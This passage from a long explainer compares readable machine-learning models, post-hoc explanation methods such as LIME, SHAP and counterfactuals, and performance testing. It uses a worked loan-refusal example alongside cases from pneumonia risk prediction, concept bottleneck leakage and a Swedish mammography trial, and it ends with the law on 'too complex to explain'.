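| Missed payment | +6 | +5.5 |
| Combination | +10 | +2.5 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Both columns describe the same model and give the same predictions for all four kinds of applicant, but the combination is the largest of her three problems in one column and the smallest in the other. A team that writes refusal letters from these terms should first choose a convention, just as it must choose a comparison group under Regulation B.

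Real credit models rarely add percentages, since the total could exceed 100%. They add log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the total back to a probability. High debt adds 0.38 and a missed payment adds 0.54, raising a typical applicant's probability from 10% to 21.8%. The lender would refuse her even without the term for the combination of the two, which adds the remaining 8 or so percentage points.

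*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an expert may be unable to justify what a readable model shows. For example, a lender might find that predicted risk dips slightly between two levels of debt because a few borrowers in that range happened to repay. A monotonic constraint prevents this by forcing the prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. The lender could then promise applicants that paying down debt will never raise their predicted risk, if all else stays the same.

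However, the constraint has to match how the world works. It would be wrong for heart rate in a medical model, since very low and very high rates are both dangerous. The constraint alone also does little to make a model readable, because a large neural network can satisfy it and still be opaque.

### How a readable model exposed a false lesson about asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of the rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

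*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how this happened. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. The rule was therefore correct about the records, but the records showed patients' risk after treatment, and the project needed their risk before doctors decided on treatment. A hospital that relied on the rule could have sent asthmatics home because earlier ones had survived in intensive care.

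The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew how to repair it, for example by retraining without the asthma column. But they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients. They trained an additive model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the rest. The model had 46 inputs and included terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but an expert could delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The project had missed the chest-pain problem in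 the 1990s because its rule-based system produced no rule about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk.

Ordinary testing would probably not have caught the asthma error. Test records from the same hospitals contain the same pattern, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better on them, and repairing it may lower its measured accuracy. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. They presumably want to predict what happens to patients who get the usual care.

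Whoever corrects the asthma term still has to rely on medical judgement, because the records cannot show how much asthma raises the risk for patients who get no special care. Any doctor would have found the rule absurd, but people could miss a less obvious mistake even in a model that everyone can read.

A team could also train a readable model to find problems in its data and then deploy a complex one. This policy is weaker than Rudin's, and the study is consistent with it too. The 1990s researchers considered it too risky because the more accurate networks might have learned harmful patterns that the rules had missed.

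### Concept bottleneck models for images

Scorecards are little use on raw images because a single pixel means nothing by itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the task in two. For knee x-rays, a neural network first predicts ten clinical ratings, such as how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs. A second part predicts arthritis severity from those ratings alone. Experts must label the training x-rays with both the ratings and the severity. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, she can correct that rating and get a new prediction. The best versions were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on x-rays and slightly less accurate on photographs of birds.

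People can read only the middle of such a model. Nobody can follow how the first network finds a bone spur, and in the knee model the second part was also a small neural network. The radiologist can see the ratings and test what happens when she changes them, but she can't check the arithmetic as she could with a scorecard.

The ratings may also carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using images of handwritten digits. Their model classified digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the concepts should have been useless and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The first network output probabilities that varied with how closely each digit resembled a four or a five,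 and the second network could use those small differences to predict the answer.

Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so engineers may never notice it. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". An explanation that cited the person's youth would have been false, even though the prediction was correct.

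Replacing each concept's probability with a yes or no removes much of the hidden information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as whatever the probabilities reveal about the answer beyond the yes-or-no values. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still reveal more than expected.

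*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test for leakage that engineers could copy. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer carry information, and retrains the model. A model without leakage should then do no better than guessing. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model that has to identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless that information gets through some other way. The paper also shows that a model can leak and still respond properly when an expert corrects its concepts. Such a model may satisfy a radiologist who wants an accurate tool she can correct,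 but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know the reasons for a decision, because the listed concepts may not be what decided it.

### Size, overlapping inputs, copying and gaming

Readable kinds of model can grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, so they showed each patient's largest ones. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, compared with an average of about 9%. That is a difference of roughly 5 in log odds, but his six largest terms add up to only 1.5. A letter listing those six would be faithful to the model but would leave more than two thirds of the difference unexplained. A team can limit the number of terms when it trains the model. For the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues built an additive model with 11 inputs and no terms for pairs of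 inputs, and it was about as accurate as the complex models.

The same patient's record shows how correlated inputs make individual terms harder to interpret. Four of his six largest terms count his hospital stays, one over his whole history and the others over the last 12, 6 and 3 months, so the model counts his most recent stays four times. Weight could be shifted from one of these terms to another with little effect on most predictions. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the curves for other inputs that correlate with it. A term accurately shows what the model calculated, but not how much that input matters in the world. Teams can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates or grouping related inputs into one sub-score, as credit models often do.

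Readable models also take more work, and Rudin concedes that many organisations lack people who can build them. Rudin and colleagues recommend starting with complex models to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with a sparse additive model, and only then moving on to trees or pairwise terms. The complex models serve as a benchmark but aren't used to make the decisions. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the insurance supervisors' association suggests a similar restriction, under which insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune more traditional models.

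Anyone can copy a model that fits in a sentence. Rudin accepts that this could wipe out the profits of companies that charge for each prediction, and she sees no solution except policy. One option she suggests is paying the creator a lump sum and publishing the model. This objection matters much more to a vendor than to a bank that builds a scorecard for its own use.

Rudin is less worried about gaming. She argues that if people can cheat a model once they know how it works, its designers probably measured the wrong things, and that improving a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. Paying down debt does make someone a better borrower, but an applicant could also raise her score by moving her debt into her partner's name for a month, and she could see from a published scorecard exactly how much she would gain. Lenders can seldom avoid every input that can be manipulated this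 way.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds that sparse, readable models tend to protect the privacy of their training data but are fragile when someone deliberately manipulates the inputs. A team with several equally good models can switch to another when people learn to manipulate the first, but each extra model it discloses gives outsiders more information about the people in the training data.

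## The case for explaining a complex model after it has decided

Teams usually keep a complex model because it predicts better than the readable ones they have tried. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But they say that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret, so explaining them requires a simpler "explanation model". Rudin disputes that complex models are more accurate on data with meaningful columns.

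Supporters of post-hoc methods also value flexibility. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that an explanation method should work on any model, using only its inputs and outputs. A team can then compare very different models, or replace one with another, without rebuilding its explanations. It can also give validators charts of the whole model and give an applicant two sentences about her own case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several methods for a complex model, because one may not give every audience enough information.

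Readable models can mislead too. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a medical outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model started to put weight on irrelevant inputs. The weights were easy to read but gave a false picture of the data. This is a good argument against linear models, but a weaker one against the additive models in the last section, which fit a curve to each input and would probably have avoided the error.

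Post-hoc explanations can also expose faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to sort online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. Their method showed that the model relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test posts had the same pattern, so relying on these words did not lower the model's test accuracy.

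Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests and a circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme conditions.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues' method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Like the imitations that Rudin criticises, it fits a simple model to a complex one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case. It works as follows:

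1. Describe the case in terms a person can understand, such as "high debt" for a loan, the words present in a text, or patches of an image.
2. Create many variations of the case by switching some of these features off at random.
3. Run the complex model on each variation and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks as it gets further from the real case.
5. Fit a linear model that uses only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

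In symbols, the last step chooses the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the complex model, z is a variation and π(z) is its weight. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short.

The refused applicant in the loan example has two problems, and LIME can switch each one on or off, which gives four versions of her case. If the real case has a weight of 1, each version with one problem has ½, and the version with neither has ¼, the fitted line gives 10.7 points to high debt and 12.7 to the missed payment. These add up to about 23 points, but her score is only 20 points above the typical applicant's. If the weights fell more steeply as problems are removed, the two figures would move towards 14 and 16. The team chooses the weights, so its choice partly determines what the applicant is told.

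Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line may fit badly if the model curves sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The choice of features can also hide the reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no single patch of the image accounts for the label. Speed depends mostly on the model. Explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

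### SHAP: an average over every order

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) leaves the team less freedom because its attributions must meet three conditions. Lundberg and Lee require the attributions to add up to the model's output, and the attribution for an absent input to be zero. They also require consistency, which means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its attribution must not fall. They show that only the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a game among its players, satisfies all three conditions.

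To calculate it, start from a comparison case, add the applicant's inputs one at a time and note how far each one moves the score. An input's effect can depend on what came before it, so the method averages over every possible order. The loan example has two orders, starting from the typical applicant's 10%:

| Order | High debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
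| Missed payment first | 30 − 16 = 14 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 9 | 11 |

The total is 10 + 9 + 11 = 30, as the first condition requires. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is ½, so debt's contribution is half of (14 − 10) plus half of (30 − 16).

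LIME can produce the same values as SHAP. If the lender forces LIME's line to pass through 10 for the typical applicant and 30 for the refused one, and weights the two middle cases equally, the line also gives 9 and 11. Lundberg and Lee generalised this weighting and called the method Kernel SHAP.

SHAP has split the 10 points from the combination equally, adding 5 to debt's own 4 and 5 to the missed payment's own 6. An applicant who sees only 9 and 11 cannot tell that the combination mattered. Lundberg and colleagues offer "interaction values", which would report the 4, the 6 and the joint 10 separately. Validators need that version to check whether the jump to 30% is real.

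### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and that none of these requires an account of the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan.

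A program can find such statements by trying altered versions of the application and keeping the one that reaches the desired result with the least change. One common approach is to minimise

λ × (new score − target score)² + distance from the real application

A larger λ makes reaching the target more important. The distance needs a common scale, since £1,000 of income and one missed payment are not directly comparable. The team might divide each change by how much that input usually varies between applicants. It should also rule out impossible changes, such as a lower age.

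Removing either of the refused applicant's two problems brings her under the 20% limit. Each takes one change, so the program can't choose between them by counting changes. Wachter and colleagues think that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, and that the choice should depend partly on what the person can change.

An applicant who mistakes an attribution for a counterfactual can miss out on a loan. If the letter attributes 9 points to debt, she may subtract 9 from her score of 30, get 21, and conclude that paying off the debt would leave her just above the limit. Her score would actually fall to 16, because paying off the debt would also remove the points from the combination. Attributions divide up the gap between her score and somebody else's, and they do not predict how her score will change if she changes something.

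A counterfactual holds everything else constant, which may not be realistic. If she pays off the debt from her savings and the model also scores savings, the predicted 16% may not hold. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating linked changes together, such as a new income and the career change that would produce it. A counterfactual also describes only the current model, so a lender that retrains before she reapplies may refuse her again. Even so, the lender can check a counterfactual with a single run of the model, and the EU's highest court has accepted the approach in principle.

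### The cost of exact Shapley values

The Shapley formula requires a score for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have 4 combinations, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. Scoring one combination may also take many runs of the model, to average over the inputs that combination leaves out.

For most complex models, software therefore samples some of the combinations and estimates the rest, so the answer can vary from one run to the next. If two reasons are nearly tied, a lender that reruns the explanation during an appeal could get a different main reason. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. Taking more samples improves accuracy but requires more computation.

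Tree models take much less computation to explain. A tree with a depth of five tests at most five inputs on the way to any answer, however many columns the data have. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm moves down the branches and tracks what share of the input combinations would reach each one, so it never has to list them. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth. Their kidney-disease model had 333 inputs and 2,300 trees with a depth of up to 5, so each explanation takes roughly 2 million steps, whereas a list of combinations would have 2³³³ entries.

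They estimated that sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain the kidney data, and more than three years to calculate the interaction values. Other researchers have since sped up the tree calculation with graphics processors, caching and, in *Linear TreeShap* (2022), polynomial arithmetic. These calculations are exact, but their results still depend on how the team defines the comparison case and the missing inputs.

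### From attributions to reason codes

A refusal letter needs a few short phrases, but SHAP produces a number for every input. The team first has to decide whom to compare the applicant with. The table shows her Shapley values under three choices of comparison. "Average" assumes that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The people who only just passed are those with a missed payment and ordinary debt.

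| Compared with | Starting score | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Average applicant | 17.5 | 5.75 | 6.75 |
| People who only just passed | 16 | 14 | 0 |

In the last row, the missed payment contributes nothing because the people in the comparison group have one too. A letter based on that row would omit the missed payment, even though she would have got the loan without it. The official interpretation of Regulation B accepts a comparison with people who only just passed when the model is a scorecard, so using this comparison group could well be lawful even if the letter leaves out something she would want to know. The rule suggested earlier guards against this by having letters name every factor that would have reversed the refusal if it alone had been different.

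Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant has many credit cards. The model ignores this column, but the applicants with many cards are exactly those with high debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two main ways to handle the inputs that a combination leaves out. The marginal method fills them in from the comparison group, regardless of the inputs that stay. The conditional method uses only values that tend to occur with those inputs. The two methods agree only when the inputs are independent.

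When the applicant is compared with the average one, the marginal method gives the cards no points. The conditional method gives 2.67 points to debt, 2.67 to the cards and 7.17 to the missed payment, because knowing about the cards is as good as knowing about the debt. A lender that used the conditional method might name the cards in a refusal letter, although Regulation B's interpretation allows only factors that the system scored. The marginal method avoids this problem, but it runs the model on made-up applicants, such as someone with high debt and few cards, for whom the model may give odd results. The marginal method seems the safer default for refusal letters. Engineers should check which method their software uses, since Lundberg and colleagues' program used a conditional calculation unless the user changed the setting.

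Lenders need to group related inputs that the model does use before ranking them. Suppose debt accounts for 5 points of an applicant's score, a short time in her job for 4, and missed payments over the last 3, 6 and 12 months for 3 each. A lender that gives two reasons in its letter would cite debt and the short time in her job. If it adds the three payment inputs together, payment history comes first with 9 points. The lender could instead treat the group as a single input, which can give a slightly different total. In the credit-card case, the conditional values for debt and cards add up to 5.33, but treating the pair as one input gives 5.75. Either approach is defensible as long as the lender uses the same one for every applicant.

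The ranking should include only groups that pushed the score towards refusal. Software often sorts by absolute size, so a long, spotless record with the bank could appear among the reasons for refusal. The team also needs a rule for near ties, especially if it uses sampling.

Poor wording can spoil a carefully calculated explanation. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the insurance supervisors' association IAIS, offers a model sentence based on SHAP: "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by 30% for vehicle type and 20% for location. The sentence is easy to read, but the customer can't tell whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium, or compared with whom. In the loan case, a similar letter would attribute 55% of the gap to the missed payment and 45% to the debt, without showing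 that neither alone would have caused a refusal. It would be more useful to write, without percentages, "You have high debt and missed a payment in March. Either one alone would not have led us to refuse you." A group label such as "payment history" is fine for ranking, but the letter should name the item within the group that counted most.

Each new release of the model can change the reasons given for decisions, even if its accuracy stays the same. A team can keep a fixed set of past applications, run the old and new versions on all of them, and look into any case where the score barely moved but the main reason changed. It should also confirm that every reason code still has an approved phrase. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly expects a record of each update and how it affects the outputs in its guidance *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant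 information*.

After release, the team can apply SHAP to the model's errors instead of its scores, to see which inputs are making predictions worse. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The overall error did not reveal the swap, but the SHAP chart for one of the rooms showed when it began. The technique also revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's records system that nobody had noticed. It would be less useful to lenders, because a loan may take a year or more to default, while a hospital knows within hours how long a procedure took.

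### Who relies on these methods

These methods are already common in finance. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the firms that used AI applied some explainability method, and more than half used at least three. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which is a general ranking of inputs, and Shapley values (64%). Gradient boosting, a tree method, was the most common type of model at 32% of uses, so many of these firms can probably calculate exact Shapley values with little computation. The survey covered 118 firms, and the published results do not show how often the explanations reach customers. The popularity of these methods also does not show that the explanations are faithful or useful, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.

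The insurance supervisors' conditional support for complex models depends on these tools. IAIS suggests that insurers could use them to explain why premiums differ or why they denied a claim, but it wants insurers to consider and document the tools' limitations. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Explainable AI for C Level Executives in Insurance* (2024) recommends using more than one method because actuarial standards are still developing. Using several methods is sensible for validation, but in refusal letters it could tempt an insurer to pick whichever explanation sounds best, unless the insurer decides beforehand which method the letters will use.

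The ICO is more reluctant. It accepts black-box models for tasks such as recognising images or speech if the organisation has considered the risks and the added tools explain enough for the setting. It warns that these tools are often imperfect approximations and wants organisations to tell the people affected so. For social or demographic data, it advises organisations to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. It says the standards of justification for credit and loan decisions "largely dictate" fully transparent systems.

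## The case for judging a model by tested performance instead

The third position is that a team can justify a decision tool by showing that it works, without having to explain how. For the lender, this means showing that its predicted default rates match the actual rates and that no available alternative predicts better. Supporters would rather the lender spent its money on that test than on a better explanation of the score.

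### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Much of the argument comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century and are still not sure how it works. The justification for both drugs is that patients who take them do better.

Doctors have also done harm by trusting a good explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes chest muscle and lymph nodes along with the breast, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more lung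 cancer and more deaths.

Supporters of this view apply it only to some fields. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a bridge from well-understood physics, so it is reasonable to expect her to explain her design. Nobody can calculate from first principles who will repay a loan, so an explanation of a credit model mostly describes correlations, which people may mistake for causes.

Supporters also draw a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. They think the mistake would have been using it to decide whom to admit, because nobody had tested it for that task. They recommend approving a model for specific tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. That would have prevented the error, but the researchers discovered the problem by reading a rule. A trial that sent asthmatics home might have revealed it too, but at much greater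 risk to patients.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that treating it as the goal hides other ways to achieve those ends. A lender worried about discrimination can compare refusal and default rates across ethnic groups. It would need to do this even with a readable scorecard, because an innocent-looking input such as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

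Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar case about health care in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubt that current explanation methods can create trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals. Researchers who work on explanations share some of this doubt. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn that a persuasive explanation may "provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable". These criticisms mainly concern post-hoc methods, so they do little to weaken Rudin's case for readable models.

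### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast-cancer screening is an unusually good test of this position. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

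| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that screening missed and doctors found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row was the trial's main outcome. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer missed cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set a 20% margin for calling the AI no worse than standard practice, so the AI passed narrowly.

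The improvement in detection is less likely to be due to chance. The table's figures work out to about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 1.4, but missed cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found after the follow-up period, or might never have caused harm. We cannot tell from these results how many were of each kind, or whether the women in the AI group will live longer.

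Even so, a health service now has good evidence that it can use this system without causing more false alarms or missing many more cancers, and nobody had to explain how the software recognises a tumour to get that evidence. The trial also tested the radiologists and the software together, which is important because an accurate prediction is of little use if doctors respond to it badly.

The trial is much less informative about an individual patient. If a clinic in the AI group recalls a woman for further tests, the figures imply that she has about a 30% chance of cancer, because roughly 6 of every 21 women recalled have it. They can't show what looked suspicious on her mammogram, or whether her own risk is above or below that average. She can manage without this information because a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. The refused loan applicant also has a figure of 30%, but no further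 test will show whether she would have repaid.

### The same standard for people and machines

Another argument for the defence is that people routinely accept unexplained decisions from each other. Debevoise's lawyers describe how a law firm chooses students for its summer programme. Interviewers may want to hire a candidate for different reasons, and nobody can say how much her grades, her knowledge of Arabic or her body language counted. The firm can still say what information it considered, who made the decision and what the main reasons were. Debevoise ask whether an AI tool that scores CVs and names the two factors that weighed most is any worse.

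Philosophers who take this side add that people often invent their reasons after the fact, perhaps without realising it. Judges have to give reasons, but appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, which may rest on an impression she could not put into words. These philosophers conclude that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a model makes the decision.

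Under the parity argument, however, algorithms should still give the kinds of reasons that people give each other, such as which factors counted most and what would have changed the result. The argument is an objection only to demands for the inner workings, so it supports post-hoc explanations better than it supports no explanation at all.

The argument also assumes that the machine decides at least as well as a person, a point the British Psychological Society makes in an article on research into people's demands for transparency. The researchers argue against holding algorithms to a higher standard when they are more accurate than the people they replace. The Society replies that somebody has to demonstrate this accuracy in each field.

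Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for algorithms and people in some situations. One possible reason is scale. If a bank has fifty loan officers, an applicant who meets a prejudiced one may do better with another, but a single model repeats its mistake for every applicant. Supporters of parity reply that some officials and courts also affect millions of people, and that high stakes justify a high standard for them too. Even on that view, the lender's model would face a higher standard than any one loan officer, because it will decide far more cases.

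Engineers can rerun a model with one input changed, which they can't do with a loan officer, who would remember the first file. It seems fair to require more information about a model than about a loan officer when it is so much easier to get.

### A conditional waiver for banks

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose tolerating less explainable models if they perform clearly better, which gives supervisors a form of the performance argument they could apply. As a possible first step, a bank would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. It might compare the two in varied scenarios with substantially different inputs, so that a good result on last year's customers would not be enough.

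Before granting a waiver, supervisors would consider how risky it would be to use the model and might require outside parties to test its stability. If the model's errors could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it quickly.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the funding a bank must have to absorb losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or setting a stricter output floor. The current floor, set by the international Basel III rules, prevents a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If those formulas gave £100 billion, the bank would have to use at least £72.5 billion. A stricter floor of, say, 85% would raise that minimum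 to £85 billion.

An output floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model. It protects the bank's depositors but does nothing for an applicant the model wrongly refuses. A lender could limit that harm by letting the model approve loans and leaving every refusal to a person, provided that person does not simply follow the score.

### When the population or the software changes

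A test result applies to the people and the software in the test. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the Swedish trial used version 1.7.0 of the Transpara system. A hospital with a newer version, or one where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, cannot assume it will get the same benefit. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes them less likely to work in new settings or harder for clinicians to work with. A model that relies on a hidden shortcut, such as the word "Posting" in the religion classifier, can pass every test until the data change.

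The usual answer is to test at several sites and keep monitoring the model after its release. Readable models need this too, since a rule that predicts arrests in Florida may fail in Ohio. But good tests are slow, and nearly five years passed between the first enrolment in the Swedish trial and the publication of these results. A team that updates its model every month cannot run a trial like that for each version, so it has to argue that the old evidence still applies, which is easier if the team understands what changed.

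### Reasons that a person can contest

A model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about someone because of a mistake in her file. Suppose one file in 500 contains another customer's missed payment. Correcting all these files would change the model's measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the problem would barely show up in a performance test. But a lender could refuse an applicant a loan because of it.

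Some philosophers doubt that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral case for such a right requires something that may be impossible to get from an automated system, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes matter, but argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

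A lender that agreed with them could give the applicant a copy of her data, correct any mistakes and run the model again. She might spot the other customer's missed payment that way, but she could easily overlook it among 400 entries if she didn't know which ones counted. Seeing her data also doesn't help if every entry is correct and her complaint is that the lender should not have used one of them.

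It matters whether a person takes responsibility for the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box systems, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every mammogram and could give her own reasons to the patient.

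### Decisions with no outcome to check

The performance defence depends on knowing outcomes, but a lender learns only whether the people it accepts repay their loans, not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The 30% default rate in the loan example comes from past borrowers. If the lender now refuses everyone with both problems, it will get no new evidence about them, and the figure will slowly go out of date.

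The lender could fix this by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it made 100 such loans and 30 defaulted, the true default rate would probably be between about 22% and 40%, which is above the 20% limit. If the lender is unwilling to pay for those defaults or for other evidence, it should not claim that testing has justified its refusals.

Some decisions produce no outcome to test a model against. The law firm may want a "good cultural fit", but no later event will prove that a rejected student would have been one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a similar difficulty with some newer uses of generative AI, for which a bank may have no readily available correct answers. A team can compare the model with a panel of experts, and can fairly point out that nobody has verified the experts either. But agreement with the panel shows only that the model imitates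 it. The performance defence is weakest for such decisions, and the stated reasons may be the main thing anyone can check.

### Kroll on inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody decided what the system was for and judged it good enough to use, and that person can explain which requirements it had to meet, what alternatives the team rejected and how the team tested it. Kroll says engineers can design even systems that rely on randomness to produce repeatable results. He calls it malpractice to deploy inadequate technology that causes harm, and he rejects the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

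One of Kroll's examples shows the limits of testing on past data. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and are more likely to repay. The pattern could be strong enough to improve the model's test results, but Kroll would have reviewers reject the model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Applicants who found out could also dress better to improve their scores. To catch this problem before release, reviewers need to know that the model uses clothing, and they can't learn that from its accuracy alone.

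Kroll puts more weight on careful validation and on a record of the team's assumptions and choices than on explaining every output, because he warns that such explanations can be "just-so" stories. Supporters of performance testing can accept most of this and agree that opacity is a choice, but still argue that better results sometimes justify it.

They cannot use complexity as a reason to give no answer. Suppose the lender chose a neural network because a documented comparison showed that it approved more good borrowers than the best scorecard without approving more bad ones. The lender could defend that choice to Kroll, whatever a court might decide. If it bought the network because the vendor's demonstration was impressive, it would have no such defence, even if the network turned out to be accurate.

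## Whether courts and regulators accept "too complex to explain"

A team that cannot explain a decision can argue that the model is too complex, that its workings are a trade secret, that nobody could have discovered the fault, or that the claimant has not proved what went wrong. Complexity alone is no excuse under US credit law or EU data protection law. The trade secret argument has had mixed results in US courts, and EU data protection law doesn't let a company decide for itself what to withhold. From 9 December 2026, an EU directive will make the last two arguments harder to use when software injures someone, but they still work in many other disputes.

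### Complexity in US credit law

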